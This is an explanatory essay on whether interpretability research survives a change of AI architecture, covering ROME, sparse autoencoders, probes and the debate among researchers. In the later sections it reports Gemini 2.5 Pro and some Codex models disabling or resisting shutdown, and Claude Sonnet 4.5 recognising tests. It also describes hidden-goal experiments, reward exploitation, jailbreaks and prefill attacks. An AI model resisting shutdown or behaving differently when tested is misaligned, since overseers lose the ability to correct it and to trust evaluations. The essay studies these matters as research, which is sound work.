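# Architecture change in the debate over the lasting value of mechanistic interpretability

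## The worry before 2025 that interpretability work would become obsolete

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that uses a neural network's weights and activations to understand or explain its behaviour. The weights are numbers the network learns in training, and the activations are numbers it computes while processing a particular input. At the word "Seattle", for example, each layer of a language model produces a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and the researcher tries to work out what they represent and what the next layer does with them.

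Most recent interpretability work studies a single architecture, the transformer. A network's architecture is the set of operations it performs and how they connect, which is fixed before training sets the weights. Most language models since 2018 have been transformers. A transformer uses attention to move information between positions in a text. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", for example, it can retrieve at the last word what it computed at "Needle". A state-space model, such as Mamba, carries a fixed-size state along the text instead of attending to all earlier positions. Any information about the Space Needle that the model uses at the end of the sentence must still be in that state.

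If another architecture replaces the transformer, some of what researchers have learned about transformers could lose its value. By 2022, people working on AI safety were raising this possibility when discussing where research effort and money should go.

### What researchers look for inside a network

The basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activation space. "This text is in French" could be a feature if activations lie further along a certain direction the more French the text is. Researchers had hoped to find one feature per neuron (a neuron is a single number in the list of activations), but many neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reviews explanations for this, including superposition, which means storing more features than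 there are dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Only two lines on a flat sheet can be at right angles to each other, but five fit if the angles between them can be smaller, and the overlap does little harm as long as few of the five features occur together.

Researchers separate overlapping features by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. It might rewrite the activations at "Seattle" as "city" plus "American west coast". A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect whether they contain a given piece of information, such as whether a chatbot's user is a child. A steering vector is a direction added to or subtracted from activations to change a model's behaviour. For example, adding the "French" direction might make a model answer in French.

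A circuit is a small set of connected parts of a network that carry out an identifiable computation. Chris Olah, in *Interpretability* (2021), gave an example from the image classifier InceptionV1. One neuron detects wheels, a later one detects cars, and the weights between them are positive only at the bottom, because cars have wheels at the bottom.

Olah's long-term goal was to reverse-engineer a whole modern network well enough that someone could rebuild it with handwritten weights. Research that aims at such a full or nearly full understanding is called ambitious interpretability. Researchers in pragmatic interpretability use whatever method works on a safety problem and judge it by how well it does on measurable tasks, for instance how many dishonest answers a probe catches.

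### The argument from architecture change

A new architecture can change a network's operations, their layout and where the network holds information. Mamba, for example, has no attention, so tools that analyze attention patterns can't be used on it. But developers may still train the new network on the same text and by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments to the weights that reduce its error. The network may also still compute vectors of activations.

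Spelled out, the argument that interpretability work will become obsolete runs as follows.

1. Researchers do most of this work on transformers.
2. The AI systems that turn out to be dangerous may not be transformers.
3. Work that does not carry over to those systems is wasted.
4. Funders and researchers should therefore put less into it.

The possibility that another architecture will replace the transformer is not enough to show that interpretability work would be wasted. Let *p* be the probability that this happens before the dangerous systems arrive, and *s* the share of the field's value that would survive the change. The expected surviving share is then 1 − *p*(1 − *s*). With an even chance of a change and 60% of the value carrying over, this is 80%, which justifies valuing the work modestly less. A near-certain change with almost nothing carrying over would justify stopping. Two people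 who give the same odds on the transformer's future can disagree about funding because they disagree about *s*. "Wasted" is also too strong a word for work that helps with the transformers in use today.

How much interpretability work survives a change of architecture depends on the kind of work. Concepts are the most likely to last, since superposition, for example, could occur in any network that has to pack many features into few dimensions. Methods come next, since training a probe, for example, requires little more than activations. Particular findings and trained tools are far more fragile, and some loss comes with every new model, whatever its architecture. An SAE fits the activations of one place in one model. It may be of little use even on a second transformer of identical design trained from different random initial weights, because that network can represent its features in other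 directions.

### Wentworth and Rumbelow

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, complained in *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?* that researchers have to redo part of their interpretability work for every new network, and more of it when a new architecture or type of data arrives. He argued that spending on science pays off because people reuse the laws of mechanics or electricity in many new settings, whereas most interpretability knowledge is "reset when the next hot thing comes out". He therefore saw little direct profit incentive to invest in it.

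On 12 July 2022 Wentworth restated the complaint as a requirement in a comment on Soares (2022), *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. Soares had warned in that post that an AI's capabilities may generalise far beyond its training while its alignment fails to follow. Asked what an ambitious interpretability agenda for that problem would look like, Wentworth said the first requirement was interpretability that carries over when the architecture or the training method changes, without large new investment each time. He also wanted it to survive shifts in a system's own concepts while the system is running.

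Wentworth proposed using selection theorems, which would prove that a broad class of environments favours a certain internal structure. If researchers found a circuit that acts as a filter in one network, they could use the theorem to identify the pattern in the data that produced the circuit, and then to find the circuit's counterpart in a network of another design. Wentworth conceded that the theorems did not yet exist. A reader suggested an easier method, which was to show two networks the same images and pair the neurons that respond alike. Wentworth answered that neurons are not always the right thing to compare, since the information can lie in directions that run across many of them.

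Jessica Rumbelow shared this worry in *A case for model agnostic interpretability* (2022) but proposed a different remedy. She saw a moderately strong case for putting resources into model-agnostic methods if adapting existing methods to a novel architecture is "non-trivial" and a shift big enough to break them is at least "somewhat likely" to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Model-agnostic methods, as she used the term, treat the system as a black box. For example, one can cover a photograph patch by patch and record how far the system's score for "dog" falls each time.

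A test that uses only a model's inputs and outputs works on any architecture, but it can miss a lot. One reader imagined a classifier that recognises dolphins by the blue background when they are in water and by their shape when they are not. Testing it only on sea pictures might never reveal that it also uses shape, but someone who had found the circuit for those pictures could work out what else triggers that circuit. Another reply was that a method can look inside a network and still apply to new architectures. Leap Labs, a start-up, nevertheless used the worry about obsolescence in its pitch, promising "future-proof" methods with minimal assumptions about architecture.

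Wentworth and Rumbelow wanted effort to go to kinds of interpretability that would last, but neither went as far as arguing that the field deserved less funding.

### Casper's answer, and ROME as a test of it

*EIS VI: Critiques of Mechanistic Interpretability Work in AI Safety*, a 2023 post by Stephen Casper, a critic of the field, objected to cherry-picked results, toy tasks, methods that do not scale and a shortage of useful tools. Casper did not list architecture change among his objections. A reader asked in the comments whether existing research would become obsolete if transformers were not the final form of AGI. Casper replied that this would be a problem but that he did "not worry a lot" about it, because some methods are model-agnostic and others have close analogues for other architectures. As an example, he wrote that ROME is specific to transformers but that causal tracing and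 rank-one editing are more general principles.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test a hypothesis about where transformers store facts. They first located the facts and then rewrote them.

Causal tracing does the locating, and it takes three runs of the model.

- In the clean run the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers record all the activations.
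- In the corrupted run they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
- In the restoration run they keep the noise but put back one recorded vector, at one layer and one position. If the right answer recovers, that vector matters for recalling the fact.

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise cut the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 and the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The two main components of a transformer layer are attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. When Meng and colleagues restored only one component's contribution at the subject's last token, the MLPs accounted for up to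 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored information about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence.

The editing step treats the last matrix of such an MLP, *W*, as a memory that takes a vector representing the subject as the key and returns a vector representing the subject's properties as the value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers change *W* so that the key for the Space Needle returns a value that places it in Paris.

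- They find the key, *k*\*, by feeding the model the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averaging the vectors that reach *W* at its last token.
- They find the value, *v*\*, by gradient descent with all weights held fixed: they search for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" and penalise any change in what the model takes the Space Needle to be.
- They then alter the matrix so that it maps the new key to the new value:

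$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Here *C* describes how keys are distributed in a sample of Wikipedia text, and it steers the change away from directions that other facts use. The added term is "rank-one", meaning it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

In tests on 7,500 deliberately false facts, GPT-2 XL edited with ROME gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases and in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also inserted the facts, but the true answer for similar subjects then remained more probable only 40.4% of the time. ROME changes one fact at a time and only in one direction, so editing "the Space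 Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs its own edit.

Little of the procedure needs a transformer. The three runs require only a network whose intermediate vectors researchers can record and overwrite, though dividing the effect between attention and MLPs requires a network that has both. The formula requires a linear layer, and Meng and colleagues note that any linear operation can act as a key–value memory. They took the idea from earlier work on a convolutional network, a design common in image models, so rank-one editing had been used on another architecture before ROME applied it to transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) later applied it to a third architecture.

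The finding about middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token does depend on the architecture, because a network without these MLPs needs a new search for the right matrix. Even within transformers, the finding is an unreliable guide to where to edit, since *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported surprising differences between the places that causal tracing identifies and the places where edits work. Some users now skip the search. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, applied ROME at a software library's default layer without tracing. Casper's answer therefore holds up for the two methods, but it gives no reason to expect findings about where transformers store facts to remain useful if another architecture replaces them.

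### Whether findings might last as well

Olah was more hopeful that findings would last. In a 2021 text for a funding call from the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, he argued that features and circuits are often universal, meaning that they recur across many models, so each one that researchers understand helps them understand future models. If he is right, much less interpretability work would be wasted than the obsolescence argument assumes. However, his examples came largely from image models, and he did not show that the same circuits would appear in a language model without attention.

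In *Why I'm not too worried about architecture-dependent mech interp methods*, a researcher who posts as StefanHex made an argument that does not depend on universality. He argued that the main hurdle is understanding even one AI that produces advanced language, at the level of GPT-2 or above, and that understanding a second should be much easier, just as a second alien mind would be easier to understand than the first. One commenter questioned whether language models are the right first case, arguing that people who ask for architecture-independent methods usually think it plausible that such models will not lead to AGI, in which case understanding them would mean understanding something "qualitatively weaker" than what matters. Another suggestion in the replies was that researchers may need only one interpretable model at each level of capability, provided they can persuade developers to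 use it.

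## Hendrycks and Hiscott's 2025 case for less investment

In March 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it was cutting back its SAE research. In April Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for more interpretability work across the industry. In May Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the field deserved fewer resources, whereas Wentworth and Rumbelow had wanted its work to take a more durable form. Hendrycks and Hiscott did not base their argument on architecture change.

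In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on the field producing an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably diagnoses problems in very advanced models, within five to ten years. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so he feared the scan would come too late. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to allocate more resources, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He mentioned architecture only in a footnote, where he described the usual choice as some variant of the transformer.

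### Why DeepMind cut back on SAEs

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already do something useful that simpler tools cannot. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests, some of which contained a jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's refusals).

The team read activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, a transformer. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation. They then compared an ordinary linear probe, which uses all the activations, with probes that could use only a few SAE features. The comparison used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including jailbreaks that the probes had never seen. The team expected the SAE probes to do better, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

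The linear probe did best, scoring 0.999 on the new prompts. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features fitted it well but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts, so the reconstruction had also lost some of the relevant information.

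SAEs did help in one way. An SAE feature for question marks separated the two classes well, which led the team to realise that only their harmless examples contained questions. They cleaned the data before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without SAEs could also reveal such accidental patterns.

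Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to the team's interpretation of the experiment. Marks argued that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not help a probe generalise, so the failure was stronger evidence about the limits of interpretability in general than about SAEs. A member of the team answered that they had also based the decision on SAEs' failures at other tasks, their known defects and how narrow their few successes were.

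According to the opening sentence of Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay in its newsletter version, DeepMind was deprioritising its work on mechanistic interpretability as a whole. In the version on the website of AI Frontiers, which published the essay, DeepMind's researchers were deprioritising work on SAEs. The website version is right, because Smith and colleagues cut back only "fundamental SAE research", kept SAEs as a tool and planned other interpretability projects, such as studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They did speculate that the field had over-invested in SAEs, a much narrower claim than the one Hendrycks and Hiscott went on to make.

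### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott first argue that AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak, nonlinear connections produce behaviour that a few of the same parts would not show. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracing every molecule. People often cannot explain why they chose a particular parking space, so it seems ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of reasoning in a model of similar complexity.

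Hendrycks and Hiscott's most concrete argument is about size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, about a billion times more than a paragraph, which takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, developers could probably have built a far simpler model in the first place. A short explanation might still capture the main patterns, but it would leave out rare cases, where failures that matter for safety often happen. For example, "the model refuses to help with weapons" could be true of almost every conversation and still leave out a jailbreak that works.

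This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model. It is weaker against seeking a long explanation that people consult in parts, the way programmers work with software too large for anyone to understand in full. It is also weaker against asking narrow questions. For example, DeepMind's linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly without anyone explaining the rest of Gemma. The worry about rare cases still applies to this probe, because attackers have had little opportunity to look for prompts that fool it.

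In August 2025, Christopher Potts of Stanford University answered a similar argument in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, without naming Hendrycks and Hiscott. He pointed out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, and that biologists have not given up. Researchers can record every activation in a network and rerun it as often as they like, which no biologist can do with a brain. But this access does not make the explanation any shorter, so Potts's reply does not answer the point about rare cases.

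Nothing in the complexity argument depends on the transformer. If it is right, it applies to any sufficiently large network, whatever its design.

### The argument from track record

Hendrycks and Hiscott's second argument is that interpretability has received talent and money for more than a decade, with returns that are "roughly nonexistent". They support this with five cases.

| Method | Networks | What went wrong, according to Hendrycks and Hiscott |
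|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation, which finds what activates a single neuron | Image classifiers, mostly convolutional | Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and typical visualisations are hard to match to a human concept |
| Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that matter most to a decision | Image classifiers, mostly convolutional | The maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values |
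| Searching for the sentences that most activate a neuron | BERT, an early transformer | A convincing pattern for one neuron vanished on a second dataset |
| Circuit analysis | Chinchilla, a transformer with 70 billion parameters | The work took months, and the explanation was only partial once the task format changed slightly |
| SAEs | Transformers, such as Gemma 2 | They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent |

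The Chinchilla case is less one-sided than it looks in this list. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how the model, having identified the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, outputs the matching letter. The study needed a large model because smaller ones could not do this. When required to answer with a letter, Chinchilla scored 68% and a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing.

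Lieberum and colleagues measured how much each part of the network adds directly to the score of the correct letter. Just 45 parts, 32 attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. The team then copied activations from one question into another to check that these parts caused the answer. Some of the heads attend to the letter of the correct option and copy it to the output. These heads seemed to find the letter with a feature meaning roughly "the *n*th item in a list". But when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this feature explained only part of what the heads did.

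Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that the explanation the existing tools produced was incomplete. But the tools did work on a model hundreds of times larger than the GPT-2 variant used in earlier circuit studies, which should be weighed against their suggestion that such methods might not scale.

The selection of cases is also open to challenge. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, lists saliency maps and feature visualisation as approaches separate from mechanistic interpretability. By that classification, two of the five failures fall outside mechanistic interpretability.

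The list also leaves out the most favourable evidence. In one experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal, and several teams tried to discover it. Neel Nanda, who runs DeepMind's interpretability team, counts this among the field's best results because most teams succeeded and one using an SAE won easily. Marks, who worked on the experiment, later noted that searching the training data by meaning was also a good way to find the goal. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that interpretability can be useful than that it was needed to find the goal.

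Research on SAEs since the essay has been mixed. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data where those features were known. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, that the negative results mostly concern concepts researchers already had in mind, and that SAEs are much better at discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. DeepMind's experiment fits that pattern, since the SAE did poorly at detecting harmful intent but found the unexpected question marks.

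### Obsolescence does not explain the failures

Architecture change did not cause the poor record, because none of the methods Hendrycks and Hiscott list worked on one kind of network and then stopped working when another replaced it. Feature visualisation disappointed on the image networks it was made for, and SAEs lost to a linear probe on the same layer of the same transformer. The record would count against interpretability just as much if developers used transformers forever. It lowers the estimate of what the work is worth today but doesn't show what share of that value would survive a new architecture.

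The BERT case does suggest that interpretability findings can be fragile even without a change of architecture. A neuron's apparent meaning did not hold on a different dataset, although the network was the same. A finding like that already has little value, so a change of architecture would make little difference to it.

Hendrycks and a co-author had explicitly discussed architecture in a 2022 post on open problems in AI safety. They wrote that models were becoming more opaque over time, from decision trees through convolutional networks to Vision Transformers, which are transformers for images. They remarked that feature visualisations are worse in Vision Transformers because these lack channels. A channel is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at every position in an image, which gives researchers a natural unit to visualise.

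That remark does describe a method losing value when the architecture changed, but it is only a few words in brackets, and the post gives no experiment to support it. It was meant to show that progress in AI tends to make transparency harder. Hendrycks and his co-author did not conclude that earlier work had been wasted, and the remark does not reappear in the 2025 essay. Several other points from the post do, such as the preference for working from the top down and people's difficulty explaining their own thoughts. In 2022 these appeared in a list of criticisms that Hendrycks and his co-author did not necessarily endorse.

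Potts addressed a different argument about durability, based on Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" that simple methods which improve with scale eventually beat systems built around human knowledge. A sceptic can infer that any improvement derived from interpretability will soon be overtaken. Potts denied that such improvements have to build in human knowledge. Early transformers, for example, encoded each word's absolute position in the text. Researchers studied the limitations of this scheme and what the models had learned. They found encodings that scaled better and helped make today's very long inputs possible.

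The example shows that analysis can lead to a general improvement, though Potts called it interpretability only "in a broad sense". The improvement was also limited to the transformer architecture. His other example, that the discovery of induction heads in transformers led to better state-space models, is more relevant to what remains useful when the architecture changes.

### Representation engineering as the alternative

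Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but they recommend representation engineering, which starts from patterns of activity across many neurons rather than from individual neurons and circuits. Zou and colleagues, for example, use this approach to find a direction for truthfulness.

1. They show the model a range of statements and ask how much truthfulness each contains.
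2. They record the activations for each prompt, usually at the last token.
3. They subtract the activations in pairs and find the direction, *v*, along which the differences vary most.

The product *h* · *v* then measures how strongly the model represents a new statement with activations *h* as true. They use *v* as a steering vector to control the model.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the largest LLaMA-2 chat model answered 29.9% of questions correctly under the standard method, which takes the answer with the highest probability under the model. When the researchers used the truthfulness direction to choose among the same answers, accuracy was 65.9% to 69.8%, depending on which examples they had used to find the direction. In a separate test, they changed a model's activations to make it more honest, and its accuracy rose by 18.1 percentage points.

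Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as mechanistic interpretability. Nanda describes it as using a model's internals to understand the model, which would include much of representation engineering. Hendrycks and Hiscott reserve the term for explanations in terms of neurons and circuits. The definition affects how to interpret DeepMind's experiment with a linear probe. Zou and colleagues list linear probes among the tools for their third step, so the result that counted against SAEs also counts in favour of reading a model's activations.

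Hendrycks and Hiscott support working from the top down by citing the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to "operate at the level of most invariances". They quote it as coming from his 1995 book, but the second half of the quoted sentence appears almost word for word in Zou and colleagues as a paraphrase, so the wording may not be Gell-Mann's. An invariance is something that stays the same while other things change, as the temperature of a gas can while every molecule in it moves. Applied to AI, the advice implies that representations of truth or harm should be more stable than the neurons and circuits that produce them. Hendrycks and Hiscott come closest here to a claim about what would outlast a change of architecture, but they do not make one. The experiments of Zou and colleagues could not show whether these representations would outlast such a change, because they focused on transformers.

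One of the essay's main reasons for preferring this level depends on architecture. Hendrycks and Hiscott observe that models often behave much the same after entire layers are removed, and infer that individual components matter less than their organisation. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) compared two kinds of image network. Deleting any single layer from VGG, an older design, reduced its accuracy to chance, while deleting one from a 110-layer residual network usually made little difference. In a residual network, each block adds its output to a running total, so information can bypass a missing block. Transformers also work this way. Their tolerance of missing layers therefore comes partly from how engineers connected them, and a new architecture might not share it.

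Representation engineering has had disappointments too. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) warns that a steering vector can pick up accidental features of its training examples, the same kind of fault as in the BERT case. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) showed in experiments that a direction that detects a concept can suppress that concept when researchers add the direction to the activations. Zou and colleagues had already cautioned that what works for reading a representation may not work for controlling it.

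### What the authors ask of funders

Hendrycks and Hiscott want to "scale down the resources" for mechanistic interpretability, and they want safety strategies to assume that it will not work out. They accept that some exploration should continue, but they think support should depend on results and not mainly on the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. The two requests are separable, since a safety strategy can assume that the research will fail without its funding being cut.

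Hendrycks and Hiscott do not say how much to cut. Their only figure for past spending is "millions of dollars" over a decade and a half, and Amodei named no sum when he asked for more investment. The 2022 post mentions several tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the US defence research agency, for the wider area of transparency. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Nanda for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that mechanistic interpretability had gone from a handful of researchers to potentially hundreds in five years.

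Potts conceded much of the case on safety. He could cite no success story, and he noted that when GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed it without finding any circuit. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams of testers in the near term. He would still invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expected behavioural tests to break down as the stakes rose and situations became more adversarial.

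Nanda, in the July 2025 interview, agreed that the ambitious hope of fully understanding models had not worked out well, but he did not want people to conclude that "we should massively scale down our investment". He had previously seen a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now saw a high chance that it would be a medium one. This change does not necessarily make the field less worth funding. For example, a 5% chance of a benefit of 100 has the same expected value as a 50% chance of a benefit of 10. Nanda no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model is not deceptive, but he did not expect any other method to do so either. In December 2025 his team changed its research strategy to reflect this outlook.

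## Nanda, Gao and others on what will outlast today's models, July 2025 to December 2026

In the July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda expected some parts of interpretability to survive a new architecture better than others. He thought models would still represent concepts linearly, as directions in their activations, but he was less confident that the representations of particular concepts would stay the same. The way a model represents deception might differ even between an ordinary language model and a reasoning model, which developers train to write out its working before it answers. If so, researchers would need a new deception probe for the next model, but they could train it in the same way.

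Nanda pointed out that probes are much older than mechanistic interpretability. They can also be used without knowing how a network uses the information they read. In DeepMind's experiment on harmful requests, the model still represented jailbroken requests as harmful, but the jailbreaks kept that information from leading to a refusal. A probe that read the information earlier in the network therefore still worked.

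Nanda also counted a study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, among his favourite results. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and their colleagues found chess problems that AlphaZero could solve but grandmasters could not, and used them to teach the grandmasters a concept the program had developed. AlphaZero is not a language model, so the study is some evidence that researchers can learn from the internals of very different systems. But Nanda knew of no other case of people extracting superhuman knowledge from a model, and he thought chess was easier than most subjects.

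In another 2025 post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda wrote that it was very hard to say what might become possible with a paradigm shift in how developers train language models or how researchers interpret them. This qualified his pessimism, since a shift could make models easier or harder to understand.

### The pragmatic turn

On 1 December 2025 Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They wrote that such ambitious work had made less progress than they had hoped. SAEs still left part of the activations unexplained, and when researchers disabled one part of a network, other parts often compensated, so the experiment did not show cleanly what the disabled part did. They did not list architecture change among their reasons.

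Models had also begun to recognise tests and exploit flaws in their training rewards, which gave researchers real examples of behaviour they could previously only imagine. But most existing techniques worked poorly on long chains of reasoning and on models that act as agents. For example, a reasoning model picks each word partly at random, and methods that use gradients cannot trace an effect back through that random choice. Interpretability methods can therefore lose value when developers use models in a new way, even if the architecture stays the same.

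The team now begins with a goal that would help make AGI safe, such as detecting deception in future systems, and looks for a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. The choice of task matters because a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score very well and still miss strategic deception. Researchers may also explore out of curiosity, but the team recommends that they stop after a set time, ideally two weeks, and find a task that tests what they think they have learned. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024, when his team was improving SAEs' scores without asking what SAEs could do.

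The team also wants researchers to try the simplest methods first. In one of its studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction.

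The post's main example does use activations. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its existing tests measured a misalignment rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the measured rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

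Nanda and colleagues note that the vector might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt that this happened, but such questions are hard to settle with only a partial understanding of the model.

### "What If AGI Is Fundamentally Different?"

The team answers the worry about obsolescence in a short passage under this heading, in an appendix of common objections. The worry there concerns AI "wildly different" from large language models, which is broader than a change of architecture. A language model built on Mamba, for example, would have a different architecture but still be a language model.

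Nanda and colleagues answer that anyone who expects such a change in architecture should also be less excited about "basically all empirical safety work". This is a fair reply to someone who wants to move money from interpretability to, say, training today's chatbots to be honest, since that research could become obsolete too. But some empirical work is less exposed, since tests of a model's answers carry over to a new architecture more easily than a trained SAE does. The reply is also no reason to keep funding empirical work instead of theory or policy.

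They then argue that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably look fairly similar to current language models. The team considers AGI within two to five years likely enough that it particularly values research that could be useful within that time. If a paradigm shift does come, they think trying hard to understand the current frontier will still be a fairly robust strategy, because researchers can adapt to whatever the frontier becomes.

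On this view, the lasting value is mainly skill and knowledge of which methods work. The team says elsewhere in the post that most insights into a model very different from future systems are not directly useful. It once used SAEs to find features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. It now thinks this work mattered more as evidence that SAEs can discover unexpected features than for what it revealed about why models make things up.

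However, similar architecture doesn't guarantee that a method will keep working. One commenter gave the example of prefill attacks, in which researchers write the opening of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. The commenter expected this to work less well on smarter models, which could recognise the trick, and suggested testing whether it still worked on a current model that had been made aware of such attacks.

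The passage concedes that more foundational research may be reasonable for people who do expect a fundamental change. But it adds that working out what will transfer is hard, and that much of the field's work "doesn't transfer well" anyway. The last point, coming from leading researchers in the field, supports an important step in the obsolescence argument. They give no examples or estimate, though, so a funder can't tell from the passage how much value would be lost. There are also counterexamples, such as the induction heads that Potts cites.

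In this case, the team advises studying topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures, such as superposition, including computational superposition, in which a network carries out more calculations at once than it has neurons to keep them separate. Whether superposition is that general has since been disputed. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the tangled neurons of InceptionV1. He credits later architectural improvements with making almost every neuron in the network's last layer easy to interpret. If he is right, a new architecture can also make interpretability work easier, which the obsolescence argument doesn't consider.

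A footnote elsewhere in the post considers how future reasoning models might pass vectors from one step of their reasoning to the next, instead of writing it in words as today's models do. The team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but finds it difficult to study productively now because of great uncertainty about what these models will look like. When the available proxy tasks are very limited, the team usually advises waiting for more capable models.

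Waiting avoids work on the wrong design, but it leaves less time if the change comes quickly. The change would affect the team's simplest methods most. Nobody could have diagnosed Gemini's confusion by reading its reasoning if that reasoning had been a series of vectors. Probes and steering vectors might still work once researchers had found the relevant directions again.

### How much the risk should change priorities

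Nanda and colleagues attach no numbers to these claims, but a simple calculation can test the first two. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose a piece of research is worth 1 unit a year for *T* years. At the end of each year there is a chance *q* that a new architecture takes over, after which only a share *s* of the research's value remains. Its expected total value is

$$V=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[s+(1-s)(1-q)^t\right]$$

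The table uses a 10% chance of architecture change each year. Its last two rows are for research whose whole benefit comes at the end of the period, for instance when the first dangerous systems arrive.

| When the research pays off | Nothing carries over | Half carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Every year for three years | 2.7 of 3 | 2.9 of 3 |
| Every year for ten years | 6.5 of 10 | 8.3 of 10 |
| Only after three years | 73% | 86% |
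| Only after ten years | 35% | 67% |

The three-year figures support the team's second claim, since someone who expects AGI soon loses little by studying current models. The ten-year figures are less favorable, especially if most of the value depends on what researchers can do at the end of the ten years.

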